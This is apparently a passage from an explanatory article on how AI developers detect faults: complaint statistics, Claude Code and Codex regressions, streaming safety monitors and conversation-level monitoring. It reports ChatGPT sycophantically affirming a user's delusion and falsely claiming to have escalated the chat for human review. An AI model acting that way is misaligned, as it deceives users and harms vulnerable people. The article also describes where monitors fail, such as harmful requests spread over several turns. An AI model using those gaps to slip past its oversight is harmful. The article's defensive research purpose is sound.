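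A fault that affects 0.8% of conversations can add so few complaints that the increase passes for normal variation. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, each with a different user, and the developer receives an average of 200 unrelated complaints a day. The fault would affect 8,000 users a day. If one in 1,000 of them complained, the developer would receive only eight extra complaints a day.

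If the unrelated complaints arrive independently, their daily number has a standard deviation of about √200, or 14. Most days therefore fall between 186 and 214 even when nothing has changed, and a rise from 200 to 208 is well within that range. Over several days the extra complaints add up faster than the random variation does. With b unrelated complaints and e extra ones a day, the expected excess after n days is en, and the standard deviation of the background is √(bn). The excess reaches three standard deviations when

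en = 3√(bn), or n = 9b ÷ e².

For this fault, n = 9 × 200 ÷ 64, or about 28 days. If the fault instead affects 16% of conversations, it causes 160 extra complaints a day, and a developer that counts them once a day sees the rise at the first count.

By then, the small fault has affected about 224,000 conversations and the large one 160,000. The small fault does as much damage because it goes unnoticed for much longer.

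The complaint numbers are made up, so the similarity between the 28 days and Anthropic's experience in August 2025 is a coincidence. The real delay could easily be longer, because complaints tend to come in bursts, for instance after a popular social media post. If this doubled the standard deviation, the developer would need 112 days. The formula also works only if the developer knows when to start counting.

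Total failures are much easier to detect. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* cites figures from Downdetector, a site that collects user reports, showing that nearly 38,000 people in the United States reported problems with ChatGPT at around 11:00 during an outage in September 2026. Severe harms can be detected without a statistical excess of reports. A single report is enough if the attached conversation contains workable instructions for a nerve agent. The calculation matters for faults where a single bad answer is weak evidence.

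### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults. The first two overlapped, and the third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The table gives the dates for both years.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days |
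|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September 2025 | 30–44 |
| Stray characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Errors in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September 2025 | 9–18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
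| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the program had sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. It had spent much of those 34 days deciding whether the complaints justified giving up the faster replies.

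The fault of 26 March was a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that Claude can see why it made its previous choices. To save money when a user returned after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

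On 16 April Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls (its uses of other software) and normally at most 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During an investigation prompted by complaints, staff ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One evaluation showed that the word limits caused a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

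Anthropic credited the people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. It also promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### How developers can get a signal sooner

Making it easier to complain also brings in more unrelated complaints, which reduces the benefit. The table extends the invented example, with 0.8% of conversations affected in every case.

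| What the developer does | Extra complaints a day | Unrelated complaints a day | Days until the rise stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all complaints | 8 | 200 | 28 |
| Gets twice as many people to complain, about everything | 16 | 400 | 14 |
| Sorts complaints into ten equal groups by symptom | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| Counts only complaints from the faulty servers | 8 | 1.6 | Less than 1 |

Grouping user reports works if the fault has a recognisable symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer, but it works badly for complaints that Claude "seems worse". A developer that watches many groups will also see more of them rise by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold for each group.

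Linking complaints to particular servers or releases helps even more, because it removes nearly all unrelated complaints from the count. Anthropic had no clear way to do this in 2025, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, its staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. OpenAI made such a link for its coding agent, Codex, after complaints grew in autumn 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how his team redesigned the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. With this and other new tools, they began sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

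Better information in a user report should also speed up the response to it. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by people had to be transferred to another team, compared with 9.3% of those raised by monitors. Engineers also took longer to resolve the incidents people reported. A monitor's ticket can include the name of the failing service and a link to instructions for fixing it, while a customer may know only that the answers are bad.

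Developers can also look for complaints in the conversation itself. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of users' messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate for the thumbs buttons. Nearly all of these signals were negative. In *WildFeedback* (2024), users expressed dissatisfaction in about 9% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. These signals are less reliable than deliberate reports. When Nam and colleagues checked messages labelled negative, 85% were actually negative. Like the buttons, these signals also miss harmful answers that the user is happy with.

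Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for problems, including ones that ordinary users would never notice. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security flaws. It covers, for example, text that an attacker uses to take control of someone else's agent and make it leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time, which lets OpenAI's reviewers reproduce it. An attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, even though it would hijack about 1,000 agents if 10,000 encountered it.

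The public programme excludes jailbreaks and policy violations with no demonstrable effect on safety, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for jailbreaks involving particular dangers such as biological weapons. A researcher who found that ChatGPT encouraged delusions would probably have to show a direct path to harm and propose a specific remedy, and even then OpenAI would decide case by case. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the count doesn't show how long each flaw had existed before someone reported it.

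### Mistaken and coordinated complaints

Users and automated monitors both make mistakes. When paid workers reviewed replies that BlenderBot 3's users had disliked, they disagreed with the users 21% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that 6.6% of the AI incidents reported by people at Microsoft were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those raised by monitors. These are shares of reported incidents, so they aren't comparable with a classifier's false alarm rate. The 6.6% figure includes reports from engineers, and staff may have filtered out weak customer complaints before opening an incident, so raw complaints are probably less accurate.

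Complaints are also easy to organise. In the invented example, 43 people who agreed to complain on the same day could produce a three-standard-deviation rise. Some users do set out to cause trouble. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* classed about 26% of the conversations as adversarial because more than 5% of their messages had been flagged. A developer can defend itself by checking the conversations attached to the complaints, since organisers would struggle to make the bad answers all come from one group of servers they can't see. A rise in complaints can therefore reasonably trigger an investigation, but not an automatic rollback.

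An investigation that finds little may still have missed something. Tibo's team saw no immediate sign of the Codex problem in its main product statistics or its own use. A group of engineers spent a week working full-time on the complaints and found smaller faults but no single large one. One of these faults, a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

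A user called johnzfitch later traced another fault, according to that user's own account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A version of Codex released on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings, had removed settings that some people's programs needed to run at full speed. Many of those affected could say only that Codex felt slow. On 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, johnzfitch posted the cause, a way to reproduce the slowdown and measurements of it. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

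## How early an automated monitor can raise an alarm

Staff can take weeks to make sense of user complaints, but an automated monitor can raise an alarm while the model is still writing its reply. Chatbots usually show a reply token by token, so an alarm partway through lets the system cut the reply off before the user sees the rest. Raising the alarm early in the reply instead of at the end barely changes detection latency, because the difference is only seconds and staff may not look at the alert until the next day. But it can greatly reduce the harm, since a user who has seen only the introduction to a recipe for a toxin can't follow it.

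A monitor with a low alarm threshold will raise alarms early, but it will also cut off many harmless replies. If it waits for more text, it makes fewer mistakes, but the user reads more of a harmful reply before the alarm. An alarm delay is therefore hard to interpret without the monitor's recall and false alarm rate.

### From scores to an alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a very simple monitor. A separate model, called a verifier, reads the text so far and estimates the probability that it is safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step t where

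s(t) < λ,

where s(t) is the verifier's score at that step and λ is a fixed threshold. A step can be a token, a line of a mathematical solution, or a whole reply in a conversation. Low scores mean danger here, so raising the threshold makes the monitor more sensitive.

Suppose the scores for a harmful reply of ten steps are 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.71, 0.48, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.10. An alarm set to go off when the score falls below 0.5 would come at step six, and raising the threshold to 0.92 would move it to step three. But a harmless reply about the history of poisons might dip to 0.86 at one step and then recover, and the higher threshold would stop that reply too.

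A single low score triggers an alarm, so long harmless replies are more likely to cause false alarms than short ones. If each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a reply with 500 checks would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Scores for neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the actual chance is lower, but the developer can't calculate it from the error rate of a single check. The developer has to run the monitor on whole harmless replies and count how many are flagged.

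### Calibrating the threshold

Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold with a method called conformal risk control. The developer collects n harmless replies of the kind its service produces and chooses a target false alarm rate, ε. It then raises λ as far as it can while keeping

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of the n replies that the monitor flags.

With 999 harmless replies and a target of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 50, so the monitor may flag at most 49 of them. To find the threshold, the developer takes the lowest score in each reply and sorts these 999 scores. If there are no ties, setting λ to the fiftieth lowest leaves exactly 49 replies below it.

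The formula adds one to each count to allow for the next, unseen reply. If that reply comes from the same source as the other 999, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has exactly a 5% chance of landing in the bottom 50 and triggering an alarm. The correction matters most in small samples. With 20 replies, simple counting would allow one false alarm (5%), but the formula allows none. With fewer than 19, even a monitor that flags no replies fails the test.

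The 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With a sample of 999, the true false alarm rate will be between about 4.3% and 5.7% roughly two times in three, and will exceed 5% almost half the time. A developer that wants more certainty can use a stricter method that Schirmer and colleagues tested, which requires an upper confidence bound on the rate to stay below the target. At 95% confidence, that would allow about 38 flagged replies instead of 49, but the stricter threshold also catches fewer harmful replies.

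Both guarantees depend on the calibration replies resembling those the service later produces. If a developer calibrates on homework questions and then launches a medical product, the calibration no longer limits the false alarm rate. The calibration also doesn't guarantee any particular recall. A developer can use the same method on harmful examples to limit the share it misses, but then it has to accept whatever false alarm rate results. When Schirmer and colleagues tried this on mathematical solutions, keeping the share of misses low produced many false alarms.

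### Alarm delay covers only the cases a monitor catches

Schirmer and colleagues report the false alarm rate, the recall and the alarm delay. They define the delay as the share of a response's steps that the model has completed when the alarm comes, averaged over the harmful responses the monitor catches.

A monitor can look fast because it misses the difficult cases. Suppose one monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful replies, with an average alarm delay of 50% of the reply's length, while another catches only the 20 most blatant, with an average delay of 10%. The second looks faster, but if each miss counted as a delay of 100%, the first would average 55% and the second 82%.

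The first experiment used wrong answers to mathematical problems as a stand-in for harmful output, because answers are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a Qwen model trained to judge individual steps. The simple threshold monitors raised their alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions that they caught. A more elaborate method, e-valuator, trains a separate estimator for each step and adds up the evidence as the solution unfolds. It caught more wrong solutions, but much later. Some of that delay may come from the additional solutions it caught, if their mistakes were subtle or came near the end.

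Schirmer and colleagues also tried using Mistral's own confidence in each token as the verifier. This takes almost no extra computation, but it performed much worse than the Qwen verifier. At a target false alarm rate of about 30%, its recall was around 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 for Qwen.

The second experiment used harmful replies from two sources. Recall was close to 1 on FineHarm, a collection of single replies with labels for each word, but stayed below 0.8 on conversations in which testers had tried to make a model misbehave. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the verifier. Their FineHarm verifier was trained on examples from the same collection, whereas for the conversations they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta that wasn't trained to judge unfinished exchanges. The conversations may also have been harder, so the experiment can't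 show how much a purpose-trained verifier would have helped.

The FineHarm result may not carry over to other text either. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), which presents a competing monitor, tested a larger verifier from the same family. This verifier had an F1 score (which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 at best) of 0.97 on FineHarm but only 0.65 and 0.59 on two other collections. It also flagged 9% of replies in a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations that Alibaba treated as harmless.

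### Waiting for more flagged tokens

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced FineHarm and the verifiers trained on it. Most safety classifiers are trained on finished replies, so when a developer runs one on half a reply, it treats the fragment as complete and often misclassifies it. In one comparison, a classifier based on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model detected harm in complete replies with 92% precision. Precision fell to 68% when it also judged every unfinished version, because it had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

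To train a monitor for unfinished text, Li and colleagues needed to know which words in a reply were harmful. They had a language model label each sentence, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. This method is crude, as they acknowledge, but it let them label about 29,000 replies without paying people to do it. They trained the monitor on the word labels and on whether the whole reply was harmful, so that it would learn to predict from an unfinished reply whether the finished one would be harmful.

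The monitor stops a reply after it has flagged k tokens, consecutive or not. When Li and colleagues raised k from one to ten, precision rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low k for a children's product, where missing harmful output is worse than interrupting a reply, and a higher k for customer service.

These precision figures depend heavily on the share of harmful replies in the test data, which is about 44%. Given that share, the false alarm rate works out to about 15% at the most sensitive setting and 1.5% at the least sensitive. If only one reply in 2,000 were harmful, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the least sensitive setting would have a precision of about 3% instead of 98%.

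On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after processing 18% of it. It stopped about half of the replies it caught within the first 10% of tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful replies in FineHarm average about 415 words, so a stop at 18% would let the user read roughly 75 words, or nearly four sentences, which may already contain harmful material.

### Alarms before and after the harm begins

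Alarm delay is usually measured from the start of a reply, but the harm may begin later. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out that Li and colleagues report how much their monitor read before the alarm, but not whether the harm had already started. De Negri and colleagues argue that researchers should mark the onset, the first token of the failure, and measure each alarm from there. If the harmful part begins at token 100, an alarm at token 80 is a warning and one at token 120 is a detection, though both might come within the first fifth of a long reply.

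The researchers tested this approach on a failure with a clear onset, in which a model begins repeating itself and never stops. For each of 3,630 prompts, three models wrote ten replies apiece, and people checked the onsets in the test data. One monitor was designed to raise an alarm only when a reply reached the maximum length, which was too late to be useful as a warning. It still scored almost perfectly on AUROC, a common measure of how reliably a monitor scores bad replies above good ones, because every endless reply reaches the limit.

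The useful monitors were probes of the models' internal activity. With a 5% false alarm rate, their median first alarm came between 137 and 232 tokens before the repetition started on two of the models, and after it started on the third. Some probes with nearly identical AUROC differed greatly in how much warning they gave, so a monitor with a good overall detection score can still raise the alarm late. Repetition is a nuisance rather than a danger, and nobody knows whether harmful advice gives such early signs.

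Some harmful replies contain little that a monitor could detect at the start. Li and colleagues describe one that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then says "However" and gives a guide for people who want to do it anyway. A monitor should not stop this reply during its opening, which is accurate and useful. *FreoStream* (2026) observes that monitors of unfinished text also block too much sensitive but harmless material, because they can't see what comes next. A sentence about how a poison works could lead to instructions for murder or to advice on first aid.

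The user's request often gives the monitor an early clue that the reply may be harmful. If someone has asked for a guide to poaching, even a harmless-looking opening to the reply is suspicious. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies in FineHarm answered harmless requests, so its results offer little evidence about cases where a user asks an innocent question, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

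*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for less obvious harms, including bad advice given in a supportive tone. It reads the model's internal activity at every token and combines three scores. The first estimates whether harm is about to begin, and the second measures whether the reply is drifting towards unsafe answers that other people have received to similar prompts. The third measures signs that the reply is responsible and lowers the total, so an emotional but sensible reply is less likely to trigger an alarm.

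AERIC then smooths the total so that a single odd token doesn't stop a reply. Each new smoothed score is 30% of the latest score plus 70% of the previous smoothed score. If the latest score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score rises to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm comes two tokens later than it would without smoothing. If the jump lasts only one token, the smoothed score never rises above 0.30.

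The AERIC researchers chose a threshold that flagged at most 10% of safe examples in their calibration data. They then gave two models several hundred harmful requests and counted how often the monitor raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of an answer.

| Collection of harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 64% | 47% |
| SocialHarmBench | 68% | 74% |

Stopping at the alarm would have withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens, depending on the model and collection. The test didn't establish which answers were harmful, so these percentages don't measure recall. An alarm would count even if it came while the model was refusing a harmful request. A false alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for most services that automatically cut off replies.

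On replies whose harm is implicit, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.71 in one test and 0.86 in another, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best existing streaming monitor in the comparison, from Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), had 0.68 and 0.82, and the confidence intervals overlap. An AUROC of 0.71 means that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one 71% of the time, so a threshold that catches most harmful replies will also flag many harmless ones.

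### Alibaba's monitor for its own models

PGuard, from Alibaba's AI safety group, works inside the company's Qwen models. Like AERIC, it reads internal activity the model has already computed. It covers 29 categories of risk. The developer can set a separate threshold for each and decide whether an alarm stops the reply, redirects it or just creates a report.

In Alibaba's tests, PGuard raised an alarm within the first 10% of tokens for 86.3% of the harmful replies it caught, and within the first 20% for 92.3%. Li and colleagues reported only 50% within the first 10%, but the two tests used different collections of replies, so the gap may not mean that PGuard is faster. PGuard's figures also exclude the harmful replies it missed, and they are measured from the start of each reply, so some alarms may have come after the harm began.

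Two versions of PGuard keep a running summary of earlier tokens, while a simpler version judges each position from the model's activity at that point. All the versions draw on the conversation's context, because the model's activity already reflects the earlier text. But the simpler version's alarms were less stable, as only 60–69% of the replies it flagged had 50 high-scoring tokens in a row, compared with about 93% for one of the versions with a running summary. A developer that waits for a long run of high-scoring tokens before stopping a reply would therefore lose many of the simpler version's alarms.

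PGuard falsely flagged 0.14–0.24% of replies in a collection of simple instructions and answers, but 4.4–5.4% in ordinary chatbot conversations. Anthropic's live filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though they screen for a much narrower range of content. PGuard's results come from public collections and test servers, so they don't show how often it would interrupt users of Alibaba's own products.

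Alibaba also tested PGuard with a slower reasoning model that reviewed its alarms. PGuard flagged 0.215% of replies in the collection of simple instructions, so the second model had to read only about one in 465. It upheld about a quarter of those alarms. Like the two-stage systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, this setup can remove false alarms but can't catch harmful replies that the first stage misses.

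Developers may also be able to avoid the expense of labelling individual words. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that finds signs of danger in a model's internal activity without these labels or further training. In Alibaba's comparison, however, it wrongly flagged 44% of replies in tests designed to provoke false alarms, while PGuard's versions flagged 4–7%. Alibaba had to choose the monitor's settings itself, so NExT-Guard's designers might have obtained a better result.

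### The time each check takes

A long alarm delay lets a user read more of a harmful reply, while a long computing time can hold up every reply. A monitor can have one problem without the other. For example, it might check each token in only a millisecond but need 300 tokens before it raises an alarm.

Suppose a model writes a 400-token reply at 20 milliseconds per token, and the monitor would detect harm at token 72, or 18% of the way through. The table compares four ways of using the monitor, assuming each check takes less than 20 milliseconds.

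| How the monitor works | Wait before text appears | Harmful reply shown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The system holds the whole reply until the monitor has checked it | About 8 seconds | None |
| The user sees the reply as the model writes it, and the monitor checks it afterwards | Almost none | All 400 tokens |
| The monitor checks each token before the user sees it | About 0.02 seconds | 71 tokens |
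| The system holds each 20-token sentence until the monitor has checked it | About 0.4 seconds | 60 tokens |

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes the sentence-by-sentence design. A small buffer holds back each new sentence until the monitor approves it, while the model continues writing. The paper argues that sentence fragments give too little meaning for stable decisions, and that checking every token means running the monitor far more often. In the example, the user waits slightly longer for the first words but sees fewer harmful words.

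Checking each token doesn't have to slow the reply if the monitor checks one token while the model writes the next. Each token then takes as long as the slower of the two steps. In tests by Li and colleagues, their largest monitor took 1.22 milliseconds to check a token and a model of the same size took 1.25 milliseconds to write one, so the monitor could just keep up. If the check in the example took 30 milliseconds, the whole reply would take 12 seconds instead of eight.

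Running both at once requires more computing power. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) says that running a separate moderation model after each reply doubles the cost of running the system, and Alibaba found that a second large model could raise it to 2.7 times the original. Monitors that reuse the main model's internal activity add much less overhead. On 63 harmful prompts, AERIC increased the time to generate an answer by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for the Qwen3Guard streaming monitor. For the eight-second reply, AERIC would add about 0.2 seconds and Qwen3Guard about six. PGuard reduced the amount of text Alibaba's test servers could produce by less than 3%.

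PGuard reduces computation partly by calculating a danger score only once every ten tokens. This can delay an alarm by up to nine tokens, or 0.18 seconds in the example. That adds little to the total delay, because most of the 72 tokens passed before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. A faster processor would shorten each check, but the monitor would still need to read the same amount of text.

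## Harm that builds across a conversation

A monitor that checks every token of a reply can still miss harm that develops over fifty replies. A turn-level classifier evaluates each message or reply without the earlier ones, so it can classify every one correctly and still miss serious harm from the conversation as a whole. A conversation-level monitor evaluates the entire conversation so far, or several of one user's conversations together. It can catch some of this harm, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm, and the developer has to keep more of what people say.

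### Why each message can pass

Suppose a man spends an hour telling a chatbot how a colleague has humiliated him, and then asks when the office car park usually empties. A classifier that checks only that question correctly passes it, because the worrying messages came earlier. People who want to misuse a chatbot can exploit this by spreading a request over several turns.

The evidence in any one message may also be too weak to justify an alarm. A user might mention that he hasn't slept for two days, then that his family can't understand his discovery, and later that he has left his job to work on it. Together these remarks suggest a mental health crisis, but a turn-level classifier gives each one a low score and doesn't carry that score over to the next message.

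Sometimes repetition causes the harm. A chatbot that tells a lonely user once that it misses him has probably done little damage. If it tells him so every night for three months while he stops seeing his friends, it may have helped make him dependent, even though the last reply is no worse than the first. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that classifying each turn separately works poorly for psychological harm for this reason. The effect also depends on the user's circumstances, which a monitor usually can't see.

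### A million words with ChatGPT

In one of the best-known cases, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation took 300 hours and that Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, believed the delusion for around three weeks. He broke free of it with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

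Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole transcript. He scored ChatGPT's messages with classifiers that OpenAI had developed during research with MIT and released publicly. According to Futurism, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Chatbots often agree with people, and neither article reports how often the same classifiers flag replies in ordinary conversations. If they normally flag 5% of replies, Brooks's conversation was extraordinary. If they normally flag 60%, a single flag means almost nothing, but a rate of 85% over several hundred replies would still be unusual, provided that the rate doesn't vary much between ordinary conversations. In either case, a developer learns far more from the rate across the conversation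 than from any one reply.

Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI hadn't said whether it ran them on live conversations. Brooks complained to OpenAI repeatedly, sending excerpts and describing the psychological harm, and received mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings.

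ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks complained anyway, but another user who believed the claim might see no need to report the problem. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

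Nolan also describes the case of Alex Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders and reportedly came to believe in April 2025 that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. On 25 April he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". Its first replies appeared to encourage him, but after its safety filters activated, it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. A reviewer alerted by the threat would have had hours at most to act, although the delusion had begun earlier.

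### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest way to judge a conversation as a whole is to keep a running total of the evidence from each turn. Suppose each turn adds 0.5 units of evidence that the conversation is harmful, and the monitor raises an alarm at 3. The total reaches 3 at the sixth turn. A turn-level classifier with the same threshold would never raise an alarm, because each turn scores only 0.5. Smoothing the scores, as AERIC does within a reply, wouldn't help, because their average would still be 0.5.

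These units can be defined exactly. If a message is 1.65 times as likely to appear in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one, its score is 0.5, the natural logarithm of 1.65. Six such messages have a total score of 3. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a total of 3 means the six messages together are about 20 times as likely in a harmful conversation (1.65 to the sixth power). A message more typical of harmless conversations has a negative score and lowers the total.

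This arithmetic works only if every message adds new evidence. A user who makes the same gloomy joke six times has given less evidence of distress than one who shows six different signs of it, but a simple total is the same for both.

Negative scores are necessary, since otherwise every conversation would set off the alarm if it lasted long enough. But they can also let a long innocent history hide a new problem. Suppose a user has 100 harmless turns that score −0.1 each, and then a harmful pattern begins that scores 0.5 a turn. The total starts from −10 and needs 26 more turns to reach 3. The usual remedy is to stop the total from falling below zero:

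new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score for this turn).

The alarm then comes six turns after the pattern begins, no matter how long the user has been chatting. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

False alarms also accumulate over the turns of a conversation, as they do over the tokens of a reply. With an independent 0.1% chance at each turn, the chance of at least one in a harmless conversation of 200 turns is

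1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

To bring that down to 1%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.005% per turn, or one in 20,000. It could raise the alarm threshold, but doubling it from 3 to 6 would delay the alarm in the example from turn 6 to turn 12. The developer can calibrate the threshold as it would for single replies, as long as it tests the monitor on whole conversations of the length its users have. A threshold that works for ten-turn chats may be useless for conversations that last all evening.

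### Scoring replies or rereading the conversation

A running total needs a score for each turn. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft developed a monitor that could supply one. It checks the chatbot's replies for eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm, but doesn't try to infer whether the user has been harmed. In four of these behaviours, the chatbot claims to be like a human by saying that it is conscious, has had human experiences, has a body or feels emotions. The other four are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and helping the user invade someone's privacy.

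The researchers fixed the definitions in advance and had language models generate 47,062 replies, mostly with prompts designed to provoke one of the behaviours. Another language model labelled each reply three times for each behaviour and took the majority answer. The best monitor has two stages, a small classifier followed by a language model, like OpenAI's monitors for biology and self-harm. On replies labelled by only one person, its precision averaged 0.86 and its recall 0.76 across the eight behaviours. The sample deliberately included many examples of the behaviours, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary use.

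They then ran the monitor on 705 conversations from a collection in which people's chats had shown signs of delusion. When a reply contained one of the behaviours, the next reply contained it 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as the overall rate for that collection. The ratio was lowest for claims of emotion and highest for encouraging attachment. (The researchers left out invasion of privacy, which was too rare to measure.)

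This clustering could appear even if the conversations weren't getting worse. A few conversations with many flagged replies and many conversations with none would produce the same ratios, even if the rate within each conversation stayed constant. A running total could be useful in either case, because a conversation with one flag is more likely to have another.

The monitor flagged 14.9% of replies in the delusional conversations, compared with 1.5% in a sample of ordinary ones. These rates give a rough estimate of how a running total of evidence would behave. A flag is about ten times as common in a delusional conversation, so it adds 2.3 units of evidence, and a reply without a flag subtracts 0.15. On average, the total in a delusional conversation would rise by about 0.22 per reply and reach a threshold of 3 after some 14 replies. At that threshold, any two flags within 11 replies of each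 other would also set off the alarm. If flags fell at random in ordinary conversations, that would happen in about a third of those with 200 turns. With a threshold of 6, setting off the alarm would take at least three flags close together, and about 28 replies on average in a delusional conversation.

The two collections came from different people and probably different models, so the estimate could be far from the true figure. Akpinar and colleagues didn't test a running total themselves. They also had no information about what happened to the users, so nobody yet knows which patterns of flags predict harm.

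A monitor that repeats the same mistake is a particular problem for running totals. In Replika companion chatbot conversations that users posted on Reddit, the language model on its own flagged 26.7% of replies as claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of these contained role-play narration, in which the chatbot describes its character's actions, such as taking the user's hand. The researchers couldn't tell whether the language model had mistaken fiction for literal claims. If it had, it would probably do so in reply after reply, and an evening's harmless role-play would soon add up to what looked like strong evidence.

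A developer can have a language model read the whole conversation each time it scores a reply. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes such a monitor to detect when users are becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.1 checks each user message and each reply several times, along with all the earlier dialogue. A monitor like this could connect the question about the car park with the hour of anger that preceded it, which adding up separate scores would not do.

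Rereading the whole conversation after every turn also takes much more computation. Over 200 turns, it means reading 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 200 = 20,100 turns of text, about 100 times as much as reading each turn once, and the repeated checks multiply that again. A developer could check only every tenth turn, which would delay an alarm by up to nine turns, or replace the older part of the conversation with a summary.

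### Warnings before anything goes wrong

A conversation-level monitor might predict harm early enough to prevent it, rather than only recognise a pattern once it is established. Three experiments have tested this in simulated conversations, with mixed results.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, borrowed a method from medicine called survival analysis, which researchers use to estimate how long patients go before an event such as a relapse. Here the event was a model abandoning a correct answer. Each conversation began with a question that the model had answered correctly, followed by up to eight attempts to change its mind, for example by appealing to expert opinion. The monitor estimated S(t), the probability that a conversation would still be free of errors after turn t, from features such as how abruptly the user's messages changed. The risk of failure in the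 next two turns is then

1 − S(t + 2) ÷ S(t).

If 80% of similar conversations get through turn three without failing and 60% get through turn five, a conversation that has not failed by turn three has a 25% risk of failing by turn five. The monitor raises an alert when this risk passes a threshold.

In a test on 140 conversations, the monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median warning of two turns. It also raised an alert in 19% of the 52 conversations that didn't fail within eight turns. A simpler monitor, which watched only for large changes in what the user was saying, did worse, raising an alert before 62% of the failures and in 32% of the conversations that didn't fail.

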